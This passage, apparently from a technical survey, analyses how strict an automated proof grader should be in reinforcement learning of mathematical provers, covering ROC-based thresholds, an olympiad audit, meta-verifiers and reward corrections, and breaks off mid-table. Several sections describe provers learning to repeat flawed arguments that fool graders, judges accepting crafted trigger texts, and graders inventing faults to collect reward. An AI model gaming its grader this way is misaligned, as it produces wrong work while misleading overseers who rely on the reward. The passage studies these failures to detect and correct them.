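Relaxing the threshold slightly raises the FPR by a small amount dF and the TPR by dT. This adds (1 − q) × C_A × dF to the cost and removes q × C_R × dT. Relaxing it further pays until these two amounts are equal, so at the best threshold the slope of the ROC curve is

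dT/dF = ((1 − q)/q) × (C_A/C_R)

ROC curves are usually steepest at the left, where the grader is strictest, so a larger required slope means a stricter threshold. The grader should accept a proof when the probability that it is valid, given its score, exceeds C_A/(C_A + C_R), which is 50% when C_A and C_R are equal.

Youden's index, J, is the curve's height above a diagonal line of slope 1, which is greatest where the curve's own slope is 1. Maximising J therefore agrees with the rule when the required slope is 1, for example when half of the attempts are valid and the two errors are equally harmful. If only 2% of attempts are valid and the errors are still equally harmful, the required slope is 0.98/0.02 = 49. Accepting another 0.1% of the flawed proofs is then worthwhile only if it also means accepting at least another 4.9% of the valid ones.

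The table applies equal costs to graders L and S, and to a grader that rejects everything.

| Success rate | Required slope | Errors per 1,000 attempts, L | Errors, S | Errors, reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 51 | 12.9 | 20 |
| 10% | 9 | 55 | 44.5 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 75 | 202.5 | 500 |

The line joining L and S on the ROC plot has a slope of 0.30/0.045, or about 6.7, so S makes fewer errors than L when the success rate is below about 13%. At a 2% success rate, L makes more errors than a grader that rejects everything. But a prover learns nothing from a grader that rejects everything, and at this success rate it learns faster from L than from S in groups of 16. Counting all errors equally is therefore the wrong way to measure their effect on training.

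### What an error costs in training

If errors are random and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the advantage gap between valid and flawed proofs equals J at every success rate. The best slope is then 1, even when q is 2%. The rule gives this slope only if a false acceptance has 1/49 the weight of a false rejection. The weight is this small because the penalties on the many rejected flawed proofs offset the effect of a false acceptance.

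Dividing by the standard deviation makes false acceptances more harmful on hard problems, because they increase the σ in the gap J/σ. At q = 2%, in a large group, a stricter threshold widens the gap if the curve's slope is below about 8 at L's position, or below about 27 at S's. Both limits are well above 1 but well below 49.

The required slope also changes as the prover improves. When a problem's success rate rises from 2% to 50%, the factor (1 − q)/q falls from 49 to 1, and false rejections begin to penalise valid proofs instead of only removing signal. A threshold chosen for the starting model can therefore become too strict. Success rates also vary widely between problems at any point in training, so one threshold cannot be ideal for all of them.

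Systematic errors are a more serious problem, because the rule gives every false acceptance the same weight. The prover can learn to repeat some of these errors, which then do far more harm than their initial rate suggests. A stricter threshold can help a flawed argument spread even while accepting it less often. If the threshold cuts the argument's acceptance rate from 80% to 70% but cuts that of valid proofs from 90% to 60%, training starts to favour the argument.

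The curve used to set the threshold can also overstate the grader's skill if it pools attempts at different problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a grader that scored attempted software repairs. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 when repairs for different tasks were pooled, but averaged 0.75 within a single task. Repairs for easy tasks tended to score higher, so the pooled figure partly reflected the grader's ability to recognise easy tasks. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the within-task figure is the relevant one.

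### An audit of 300 olympiad proofs

Moshkov and colleagues compared several thresholds on complete prose proofs. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), their Nemotron system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. It used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example proofs and assessments, and one trained by reinforcement learning (RL).

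For each problem, the three versions together wrote 384 proofs in the first round. The SFT and RL versions then each graded every proof eight times without a reference solution, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1 each time. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1. If no proof passed, it revised up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs using the graders' criticisms and graded the results, for at most eight rounds.

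To test the 16-out-of-16 rule, the team audited 300 proofs from a run on 30 other problems: the 25 that the panel had accepted and 275 that it had not, chosen to cover a range of scores. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 marked each proof out of 7, and only proofs that received 7 counted as valid. The published percentages imply that 123 proofs were valid and 177 flawed. The false acceptance rate is the share of the 177 flawed proofs that were accepted.

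| Votes needed | Flawed proofs accepted (of 177) | Valid proofs accepted (of 123) | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 2 | 23 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 0.18 |
| 14 of 16 | 30 | 50 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 0.24 |
| 12 of 16 | 45 | 85 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 0.44 |

Allowing two dissenting votes instead of none let in 27 more valid proofs and 28 more flawed ones. Allowing four let in a further 35 valid proofs and only 15 more flawed ones. The middle threshold is therefore a poor compromise. Its point on the ROC plot lies below the line joining the other two, so at least one of them does less total harm, however harmful each type of error is. On this set of proofs, unanimity is better than requiring 12 votes if a false acceptance is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false rejection.

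These figures are uncertain because the proofs come from only 30 problems. The 95% interval for the false acceptance rate with 14 votes runs from 6.5% to 27.9%, and the middle threshold's weakness could be due to chance. The audit is useful for comparing thresholds, but it does not measure error rates over everything the system wrote, because it contains an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs.

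Maximising J would have led to a very different choice. The panel with the highest J in the audit, 0.46, used only the general release and required eight out of eight votes. It accepted 95 valid proofs and 56 flawed ones, so 37% of the proofs it accepted were flawed.

Which models vote matters as much as how many votes a proof needs. Requiring all of the SFT version's votes, with no other model voting, let through eight flawed proofs. Adding the RL version's eight votes removed six of them, while adding the general release's votes instead removed only two. Adding the general release's votes to the 16 from the SFT and RL versions led to the rejection of two more valid proofs and no more flawed ones.

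Two flawed proofs passed all 24 judgments by the three versions. The jury had deducted one point from one of them for a minor fault in its use of quantifiers. The other scored 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion. No threshold based on these votes could have separated either proof from the valid ones that also passed all 24 judgments.

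### Two problems that the jury also over-credited

The audit's labels come from other language models, and the competition showed that such models can give proofs too much credit. The official graders gave the system's proofs for Problems 3 and 6 one point each, but the system's own graders and the jury of three models had both given them more. Both put the system's total at about 32 points instead of the official 30, and these two problems account for the whole difference.

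The jury had no reference solutions or official marking schemes. It made the same mistake even though its models come from different companies than Nemotron. If it also made this mistake in the audit, some of the 23 accepted proofs that it counted as valid were flawed, and the actual false acceptance rate at 16 votes is above 1.1%. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the error to a blind spot that the models share, which more votes from similar models would not correct.

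### Why search needs a strict threshold

In the Nemotron search, a false acceptance is usually much worse than a false rejection. Once the panel accepts a proof, the search for that problem ends after the current round, so a false acceptance can leave the system with an invalid proof and no further attempts. A rejected proof stays in the pool. The system can revise it later or submit it if no proof passes, so a false rejection usually only causes a delay.

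On Problem 6, the team let the search run beyond the end of the contest, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes it produced a better proof. The panel did not accept this proof either, but it scored higher than the submitted one, and independent mathematicians unofficially gave it 4 points out of 7.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for a simple search that makes N independent attempts at a problem and submits a random one of those the grader accepts. The probability of submitting a valid proof is

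precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

where a is the grader's overall acceptance rate. The second factor is the chance that the grader accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor does not depend on N, so precision is the ceiling. The table gives the result for L and S at a 2% success rate.

| Attempts | L | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 18% | 17% |
| 64 | 27% | 47% |
| 384 | 27% | 71% |

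The lenient threshold (L) does slightly better when the search is limited to a few attempts, because the strict threshold (S) often accepts nothing. By 64 attempts, L has stopped improving and S does much better. A developer who can run many attempts should therefore choose a stricter threshold than one who can run only a few.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this ceiling in programming tasks, where incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. A weak model's accepted programs could be wrong so often that even unlimited attempts would not match a single attempt by a stronger model. With a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be harder, so programs accepted late in a search are more likely to be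 wrong.

### The left end of the curve

The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, R = TPR/FPR, because precision equals qR ÷ (qR + 1 − q), where q is the success rate. For S, R is 120, which gives a ceiling of 71% at a 2% success rate. A 90% ceiling at the same success rate would require R = 441, so a grader that accepts 60% of correct proofs could accept only about one flawed proof in 735.

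As the threshold rises, R approaches the slope of the ROC curve at its left end, where the false acceptance rate is close to zero. If some flawed proofs receive the highest possible score, as two did in the Nemotron audit, R stays finite however high the threshold is. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) proves that the shape of the ROC curve determines accuracy on each problem for two common kinds of search. One draws attempts until the grader accepts one, and the other draws a fixed number and keeps the highest-scoring one. The first is more accurate for the same amount of computation, but their accuracy approaches the same limit as computation increases.

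According to *ROC-n-reroll*, results from short searches cannot in general predict that limit. Results from a short search depend on parts of the curve that hardly matter in a long one, so two graders can perform equally well with ten attempts and very differently with a thousand. Youden's index cannot in general predict the limit either, because it describes a single point on the curve that may be far from the left end.

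Adding votes does not always raise precision, the share of accepted proofs that are valid. Suppose a third of the flawed proofs are deceptive, and a single check accepts 95% of valid proofs, 70% of deceptive ones, and 5% of the other flawed proofs. With many checks and a majority rule, the grader accepts nearly all the valid and deceptive proofs and rejects nearly all the others. The true acceptance rate rises by a factor of 1.05, but the false acceptance rate rises by a factor of 1.25, from 27% to 33%. If 10% of attempts are valid, precision falls from 28% to 25%.

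Iyengar proves that this comparison of growth factors decides whether extra votes raise or lower the ceiling. Real judges met the condition for extra votes to lower the ceiling on MATH-500, a set of competition problems where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A unanimity rule avoids this particular problem because extra votes can only reduce both acceptance rates.

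A developer can test thresholds on a small labelled sample. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, takes several attempts per task, typically 8 to 64, each with a correct label and the grader's verdict. From these, it uses the success formula to choose the models, the number of attempts, and either the number of checks or the threshold. Across several tests in mathematics, science and code, its choices were within 0.8 percentage points of the best available, while every fixed rule, such as always asking more judges, fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. The predictions only need to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects every option equally doesn't change the choice.

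### Precision or Youden's index

No single acceptance ends training, and researchers disagree about which quantity to optimise. Gupta and Joshi list this as an open dispute, with some advice favouring precision and some favouring J. An experiment by Plesner and colleagues seemed the most likely to settle the dispute, but it could not, because swapping its two error rates left the training signal unchanged.

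In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue for precision. They trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answered each problem eight times, and an automated system translated the most common answer into Lean and tried to prove it correct. If the proof succeeded, the attempts with that answer received the reward. If it failed, a fallback reward slightly penalised the most common answer and gave the others positive or negative rewards, so that the eight attempts still provided a training signal.

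Chen and colleagues varied how many times the system could try to find a Lean proof. With one try, it confirmed about 30% of the correct answers, and with 16 it confirmed nearly 90%. Precision stayed near 85% throughout, and mistakes in translating problems into Lean caused most of the wrong confirmations. The trained models ended with similar accuracy in every case, and Chen and colleagues conclude that high precision matters most for successful training.

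Precision hardly varied in the experiment, so the results show that training tolerated false rejections. They don't show what would have happened with lower precision. The results also fit the theory of Rad and colleagues. If half of the checked answers were correct, J would have risen from about 0.25 with one try to 0.74 with 16. Under that theory, such a change affects the speed of learning but not its end point.

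The fallback reward also made false rejections less harmful. At the start of one run, the Lean check failed for 47% of groups. When Chen and colleagues gave such groups no reward, the average score across nine benchmarks fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the model, compared with 1.3 to 9.7 points when they rewarded the unconfirmed majority answer. A strict grader without a fallback would therefore probably do worse than the main result suggests, but still better than one that rewards the majority answer.

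A comparison with a language-model judge doesn't distinguish between the two criteria either. Models trained with the Lean system scored 3.5 to 4.0 points higher on mathematics than those trained with the judge. The Lean system accepted fewer correct answers (88.0% versus 96.1%), but it had higher precision (84.5% versus 75.9%) and, if half of the answers were correct, a higher J (about 0.72 versus 0.66). The two methods also differed in other ways, including the fallback. Both checked final answers, so even a perfect Lean check would have rewarded a correct answer with invalid reasoning.

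Rad and colleagues' argument for J applies when errors are random, training averages over many verdicts, and groups are large enough or problems easy enough that most groups contain an accepted proof. Low precision then does little harm, but their two runs at J = 0.3 showed that even under these conditions J is not a complete guide.

Precision matters more when nothing offsets a false acceptance, as in a search that submits a single proof or in supervised fine-tuning, where a developer trains a model to imitate accepted proofs. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a grader's false acceptances end up in such fine-tuning datasets. These contain no rejected proofs to counteract the false acceptances, so if precision is 67%, a third of the examples teach flawed arguments. A grader that is adequate for GRPO could therefore be unsuitable for building this kind of dataset.

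If the prover can learn to trigger a false acceptance, neither measure is enough, because both average over all flawed proofs. The developer then needs a threshold at which valid proofs pass more often than any kind of flawed proof the prover can repeat. If no threshold achieves this, the developer has to change the grader.

An experiment that varied only strictness would help settle the dispute for proofs. It would train copies of one prover with the same grader and scores, change only the threshold, and have experts mark the results. None of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey trained a prover on graded prose proofs, and neither Qu and colleagues nor Moshkov and colleagues report such a comparison for their provers. The Nemotron audit tested different thresholds on existing proofs but did not retrain the prover with each one.

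### A hard cut-off or the average score

A developer with several verdicts per proof can avoid a threshold by using the share of favourable votes as the reward. For example, a panel of 16 might grade a group of 16 attempts and give 15 favourable votes to a valid proof, 12 to a flawed but persuasive one, and two to each of the other 14. The table shows the GRPO advantages under four rules.

| Attempt | 16 votes needed | 14 votes needed | 12 votes needed | Average score |
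|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof, 15 votes | 0 | +3.87 | +2.65 | +3.01 |
| Persuasive flawed proof, 12 votes | 0 | −0.26 | +2.65 | +2.23 |
| Each other attempt, 2 votes | 0 | −0.26 | −0.38 | −0.37 |

The cut-off at 14 gives the best result here, but only because it falls between the two best proofs. If their vote counts were swapped, the cut-off would reinforce only the flawed one. The average is less sensitive to such chance differences in votes and still gives a signal when a strict cut-off gives none, but it always reinforces the persuasive flawed proof to some extent.

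Averaging also separates valid proofs from flawed ones less well than a threshold can. In the earlier example of independent checks, requiring two to agree raised J from 0.65 to 0.81. With averaging, the difference between the mean scores of valid and flawed proofs would stay at 0.65 however many checks the developer added. Adding checks would make each average less noisy, though, which helps when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

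Like other forms of partial credit, the average vote is riskiest as a reward when a group contains no valid proof, because a few stray votes can then give a flawed attempt a large advantage. Setting every score below some minimum to zero would prevent this while keeping the finer distinctions among the better proofs. This brings back a threshold, but it is lower and its exact value matters less.

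Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which soft scores worked and a hard filter did not. The checker's precision was only 25–39%. Using its verdicts to weight the votes for each answer beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers it rejected made training worse. The test used problems that have final answers, and there is no matching test with prose proofs.

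The Nemotron system uses both methods. It stops searching when the panel unanimously accepts a proof, and it uses average scores to choose which proofs to revise and which to submit. On the 30 development problems, the panel accepted a proof for 25, and the jury gave these proofs 167 points. For the other five, the system submitted the proof with the highest average score, which added 21 of a possible 35 points.

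## Measuring and correcting grading errors as training proceeds

A threshold chosen before training suits the proofs that the starting prover writes, but training changes those proofs. The prover succeeds more often, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot, and it writes more of whatever the grader accepts. The grader's error rates can therefore change even if the grader and its threshold stay the same.

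### Flaws that become harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key, and measured how the chance of catching a wrong answer depended on which model wrote it. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate was 32% for answers by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% for those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges accepted a larger share of the wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them, while their acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly with the writer's ability.

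Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o, the more capable judge, improved the results of filtering little more than the small Qwen2.5-7B did.

This comparison is between different models, not stages of one model's training, and it defines correctness by the final answer. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat it as a hypothesis that graders with an answer key get worse during training. The evidence is more direct for graders without an answer key. In the word-problem experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 91% over two rounds of training.

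A developer who tracks only precision can miss such a change. At a 2% success rate, 71% of the proofs that grader S accepts are valid. If the success rate rises to 30% while S's false acceptance rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, precision improves to 84%, even though a flawed proof is now ten times as likely to pass.

### Why the reward needs an independent grade beside it

The average reward is ambiguous too. With S and a 10% success rate, the grader accepts 6.5% of attempts. If that share later rises to 24%, the success rate may have risen to about 39%, or it may have stayed at 10% while the false acceptance rate rose to 20%.

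More detailed logs do not resolve the ambiguity. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a record of every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient in a run has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. A monitor that relies on this record alone therefore cannot tell the two cases apart. The result does not apply to an expert or a second grader who can follow the mathematics, because the proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness.

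Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring FPR and FNR separately on the trained model's outputs, at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward. They also advise reporting which grader produced the final evaluation. This matters for *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, in which Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove textbook exercises while consulting the textbook. A proof earned the reward only if GLM-5.2, which had a reference solution, approved it in all eight reviews. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 51.5% to 79.5%, but the same grader measured both figures under the same rule.

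Suppose the grader started with a false acceptance rate of 15% and a false rejection rate of 21%, close to those measured for a different eight-pass grader on university-level proofs. By a rough calculation, the false acceptance rate would have had to reach about 80% for grader drift to explain the whole gain. That seems unlikely with a reference solution available, but a smaller rise could explain part of the gain, and only an independent grade could measure it.

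### How many proofs experts need to mark

Suppose a developer knows that the grader's false acceptance rate was 1% at the start of training and wants to detect a rise to 5%. Experts mark a random sample of the prover's current proofs, and the developer counts how many of the flawed ones the grader accepted. With 110 flawed proofs, the expected count is 1.1 if the rate is still 1% and 5.5 if it has reached 5%. An alarm set at four or more accepted flawed proofs would go off 2.5% of the time if the rate hadn't changed, and would detect the rise 81% of the time.

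Experts must mark more than 110 proofs to find 110 flawed ones. The table assumes a 10% success rate and a grader that accepts 60% of valid proofs. Its last row shows a cheaper plan in which experts mark only proofs the grader accepted.

| Proofs to mark | Number | Alarm | False alarms at 1% | Detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample with 110 flawed | about 122 | 4 or more flawed proofs accepted | 2.5% | 81% |
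| Random sample with 132 flawed | about 147 | 4 or more flawed proofs accepted | 4.4% | 90% |
| Accepted proofs only | 15 | 5 or more flawed | 3.7% | 84% |

The last plan needs so few labels because a rise in the false acceptance rate from 1% to 5% increases the flawed share of accepted proofs from 13% to 43%. However, that share also depends on the success rate. If the prover had meanwhile reached a 50% success rate, only 8% of accepted proofs would be flawed at the new rate, and the alarm would almost never go off. The developer can correct for this by calculating

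FPR = acceptance rate × flawed share of accepted proofs ÷ (1 − q)

The success rate q requires some marked rejections as well, but while q is low, a rough estimate is enough.

If the starting rate is also uncertain, comparing the two dates takes roughly 225 flawed proofs from each. The Open Proof Corpus's 13 judges each marked about 96 proofs per week, so a sample of 122 would take one judge a little over a week. It is better to draw each proof from a different problem, because proofs of the same problem often share a flaw and so add less information.

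Mistakes by the experts can make a grader's low error rate look higher than it is. If experts mislabel 5% of proofs, as the agreement between those judges implies, and half of the attempts are valid, a grader with a true FPR of 1% appears to have an FPR of about 4%. Most of its apparent false acceptances are valid proofs that an expert marked invalid. A second expert should therefore check every apparent false acceptance before the developer changes the threshold.

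Marking accepted proofs also reveals errors that don't show up in an average. The grader described earlier had a 1% false acceptance rate but nearly always accepted one particular flawed argument. At the start, only 1% of attempts used that argument, but it made up 44% of the accepted proofs. A random sample of ten accepted proofs would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one example, long before most attempts used the argument.

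False rejections are harder to measure. At a 10% success rate, only about 4% of the proofs that S rejects are valid, so a random sample of 100 rejections would contain about four valid proofs. A developer can check more of the rejections that scored just below the threshold, where valid proofs are more common, and then weight the results to represent all rejections.

### Training a grader to report real faults

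When an audit shows that the grader has fallen behind the prover, the developer has to improve the grader. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this by training the two models in turn. Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 proof problems from competitions. An existing model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the grader, which had to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward, provided it used the required format, was

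1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the experts' score and s′ is the grader's. This rewards the right score even if the reasons are false. A grader that gives a flawed proof 0 because of a fault it has made up gets full reward. If 80% of the training proofs deserved 0, a grader that invented a fatal fault in every proof would earn at least 0.8 on average, while rejecting every valid proof.

To prevent this, experts also scored the grader's written analyses. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the grader's score. The researchers multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The table shows the effect when the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

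| Experts' score | Grader's analysis and score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports the real fault, gives 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Invents a fault, gives 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Reports no fault, gives 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Invents a fault, gives 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Reports no fault, gives 1 | 1 | 1 |

The old reward penalised missed faults and faults invented in valid proofs. The new one also removes the reward for inventing faults in flawed proofs. Otherwise, the habit could develop there and spread to valid proofs.

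On held-out proofs, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied the training reward, so the improvement may partly come from the grader adapting to how the meta-verifier scores analyses. The quality of the analyses mattered even without more accurate scores, because the next stage, which replaced the experts' labels, required reliable analyses.

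### Relabelling as the prover improves

Shao and colleagues next trained the prover, using the grader's score as its main reward along with a smaller reward for accurate self-assessment. The improved prover wrote proofs with flaws that the grader could miss on a single reading. Those proofs were the most useful ones for retraining the grader, but also the slowest for experts to mark. An automatic procedure therefore labelled them:

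1. The grader analyses each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault m times, and the analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of these checks support it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof receives 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the training set.

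A hypothetical example shows how this handles both kinds of error. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the fault in a flawed proof and a 20% chance of reporting a nonexistent one in a valid proof. The meta-verifier confirms every real fault and 5% of the nonexistent ones. Each proof gets 32 analyses, a "flawed" label requires three confirmations, and all errors are independent.

| Proof | Labelled flawed | Labelled valid | Undecided |
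|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 96.8% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Valid | 0.4% | 72.5% | 27.1% |

The repeated analyses catch faults that one reading usually misses, and the meta-verifier keeps them from marking valid proofs as flawed. Without it, the procedure would label 96.8% of the valid proofs as flawed. Discarding undecided proofs keeps the labels accurate, but in this example it removes over a quarter of the valid proofs and few of the flawed ones. The grader would then train on too few valid proofs that look suspicious, which are the examples it most needs to learn not to reject such proofs.

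However, if the grader missed a flaw in all 32 analyses, the proof would be labeled "valid", and that label would train the next grader to accept the flaw. Shao and colleagues also started each prover from the current grader, and each later grader from a model that could both prove and grade, so the prover and grader are likely to miss the same flaws.

The automatic procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. The competition results are stronger evidence because experts marked the proofs. With extensive search, the final model earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam and fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs that fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. These results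 show that the whole system worked on those problems, but they do not give the grader's error rates during training.

A test with much simpler errors shows why the relabelling has to continue. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Li and colleagues in which certain short texts made a judge accept wrong answers. Retraining the judge on known examples reduced its average false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that those acceptances had caused. However, a new search still found texts that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

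### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

Another approach leaves both the grader and its threshold alone and adjusts the rewards. If errors are random and the developer knows their rates, replacing each reward r with

(r − FPR) ÷ J

makes the average reward 1 for valid proofs and 0 for flawed ones, as with a perfect grader. For S, an accepted proof then earns 1.67 and a rejected one −0.008. This is called a backward correction.

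Standard GRPO cancels this correction, as it does any uniform shift or rescaling of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives two versions that avoid the cancellation. The first does not divide by the standard deviation. The second subtracts the variance that the errors add to estimate the standard deviation of correct rewards, and divides by that estimate.

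The table shows accuracy on school-level word problems for the first version. With correct rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

| Model | Source of errors | FPR | FNR | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 30% | 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips | 10% | 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
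| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The two rows for AceMath-7B-RM are the most relevant to a strict grader because its error rates are close to S's. On programming problems with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were only 1.5 and 0.1 points.

When all problems share one pair of error rates, the first version multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so training still favours the same attempts. The correction mainly strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which a developer could also do by reducing the penalty. This may explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored higher with corrected errors than with no errors, although El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation.

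Some of the gains may also be due to chance. As a control, they applied the reward correction to standard GRPO, where it should cancel completely. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. They take the drop as evidence that the adjusted standard deviation is necessary, but a correction that leaves the advantages unchanged can only show how much results vary between runs. The 6.7-point gain with AceMath-7B-RM exceeds that variation and is convincing, but the 2.3-point gain is within it.

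The second version can be risky on hard problems. If L accepts one attempt out of 16, standard GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87, while the corrected formula gives it +7.8 because the expected false acceptances account for most of the group's variance. At a 2% success rate, most of L's acceptances are false, so the largest updates would often reinforce flawed proofs. This makes individual training steps much noisier.

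Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also derive a forward correction, which needs only the false rejection rate (FNR). For instance, if accepted attempts get a weight of FNR and rejected ones get −(1 − FNR), the average weight is 0 for valid proofs and −J for flawed ones, whatever the false acceptance rate. In their tests, the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and was more stable when errors were heavy. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, when false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real checkers' errors, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

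### Where gradient corrections fail

Both methods assume that every flawed answer is equally likely to be accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates. Neither method has been tried on false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger.

The grader that favours one flawed argument has an average FPR of 1% and an average J of 0.59. After a backward correction, valid proofs receive an average reward of (0.60 − 0.01)/0.59 = 1, but the favoured argument receives (0.95 − 0.01)/0.59 = 1.59. The correction leaves the flawed argument's advantage over valid proofs intact and can make the argument spread faster.

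The error rates also go out of date. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them once, using 747 right and 747 wrong answers. Their theory guarantees an estimate of J within 0.108 of the true value 95% of the time, while an ordinary standard error gives a margin of about 0.045. But they made the wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones, so the estimates may not apply to a model's own mistakes, let alone those it makes after training. They leave rates that vary by problem or change during training to future work.

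### A second opinion on rejected proofs

Cai and colleagues estimate the false rejection rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough for the estimate. The recheck can also overturn rejections, as TinyV does, but the evidence for rechecking comes from work with checkers that seldom accept wrong answers.

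For a proof grader, the result depends mainly on the second grader's false acceptance rate, because most rejected proofs are flawed. Out of 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate, S rejects 40 valid proofs and about 896 flawed ones. A second grader that accepts 80% of these valid proofs and 10% of the flawed ones would restore 32 valid proofs and let in 90 flawed ones. One that accepts 50% of the valid proofs and 1% of the flawed ones would restore 20 and let in nine. The second grader therefore has to be strict, even though it is meant to correct excessive strictness. Using it only to estimate the false rejection rate avoids adding false acceptances.

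### Audits that change the reward

Rechecking accepted proofs addresses the more dangerous grading error, which is accepting a wrong proof. Moya and colleagues prove that a method using only the training record cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses. They then construct a correction from audits that reveal whether some accepted responses are right. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the grader's reward, it makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall. The theory assumes that the grader never rejects a correct response, which is far from true of S.

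A simple calculation indicates how many accepted proofs a developer would have to audit. Suppose an audit always finds the truth, and a flawed proof that it exposes earns −λ instead of 1. If the grader accepts the favoured argument 95% of the time and audits cover a share α of acceptances, that argument earns an average of

0.95 × (1 − α(1 + λ))

This falls below the 0.60 that valid proofs earn when α(1 + λ) exceeds 0.37. With λ = 0, audits must cover 37% of accepted proofs. With λ = 9, 3.7% would be enough in principle, but an auditor's mistake would then lower a valid proof's reward far more. Standard GRPO also weakens large penalties, because no attempt in a group of 16 can have an advantage below −3.87.

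Egashira and colleagues ran arithmetic experiments with exploitable false acceptances, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. With exact rewards in every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse took exact rewards in every second step, and the models still produced the trigger afterwards. At QED-Nano's 1,024 attempts per step, experts could not supply so many labels. Even if they marked only accepted proofs, at a 10% success rate they would have about 66 to mark per step with S and 138 with L. Audits of this size would need a slower, more reliable grader, with experts checking a small sample of its verdicts.

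Some audits are possible before training. In Zhang's study of incomplete programming tests, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances. The repairs did little to improve the trained model's ability because those errors had done little harm. For proofs, developers could similarly collect a few attempts at each problem and have experts repair the marking schemes that accept flawed proofs.

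### Dropping doubtful proofs or penalising them

A developer may suspect, but not be sure, that an accepted proof is flawed, for example because the checks disagree. The table shows four ways to treat such a proof in a group of 16 that also contains one accepted valid proof and 14 ordinary rejections.

| Treatment of the doubtful proof | Its advantage | Valid proof | Each rejected proof |
|---|---|---|---|
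| Accept, reward 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
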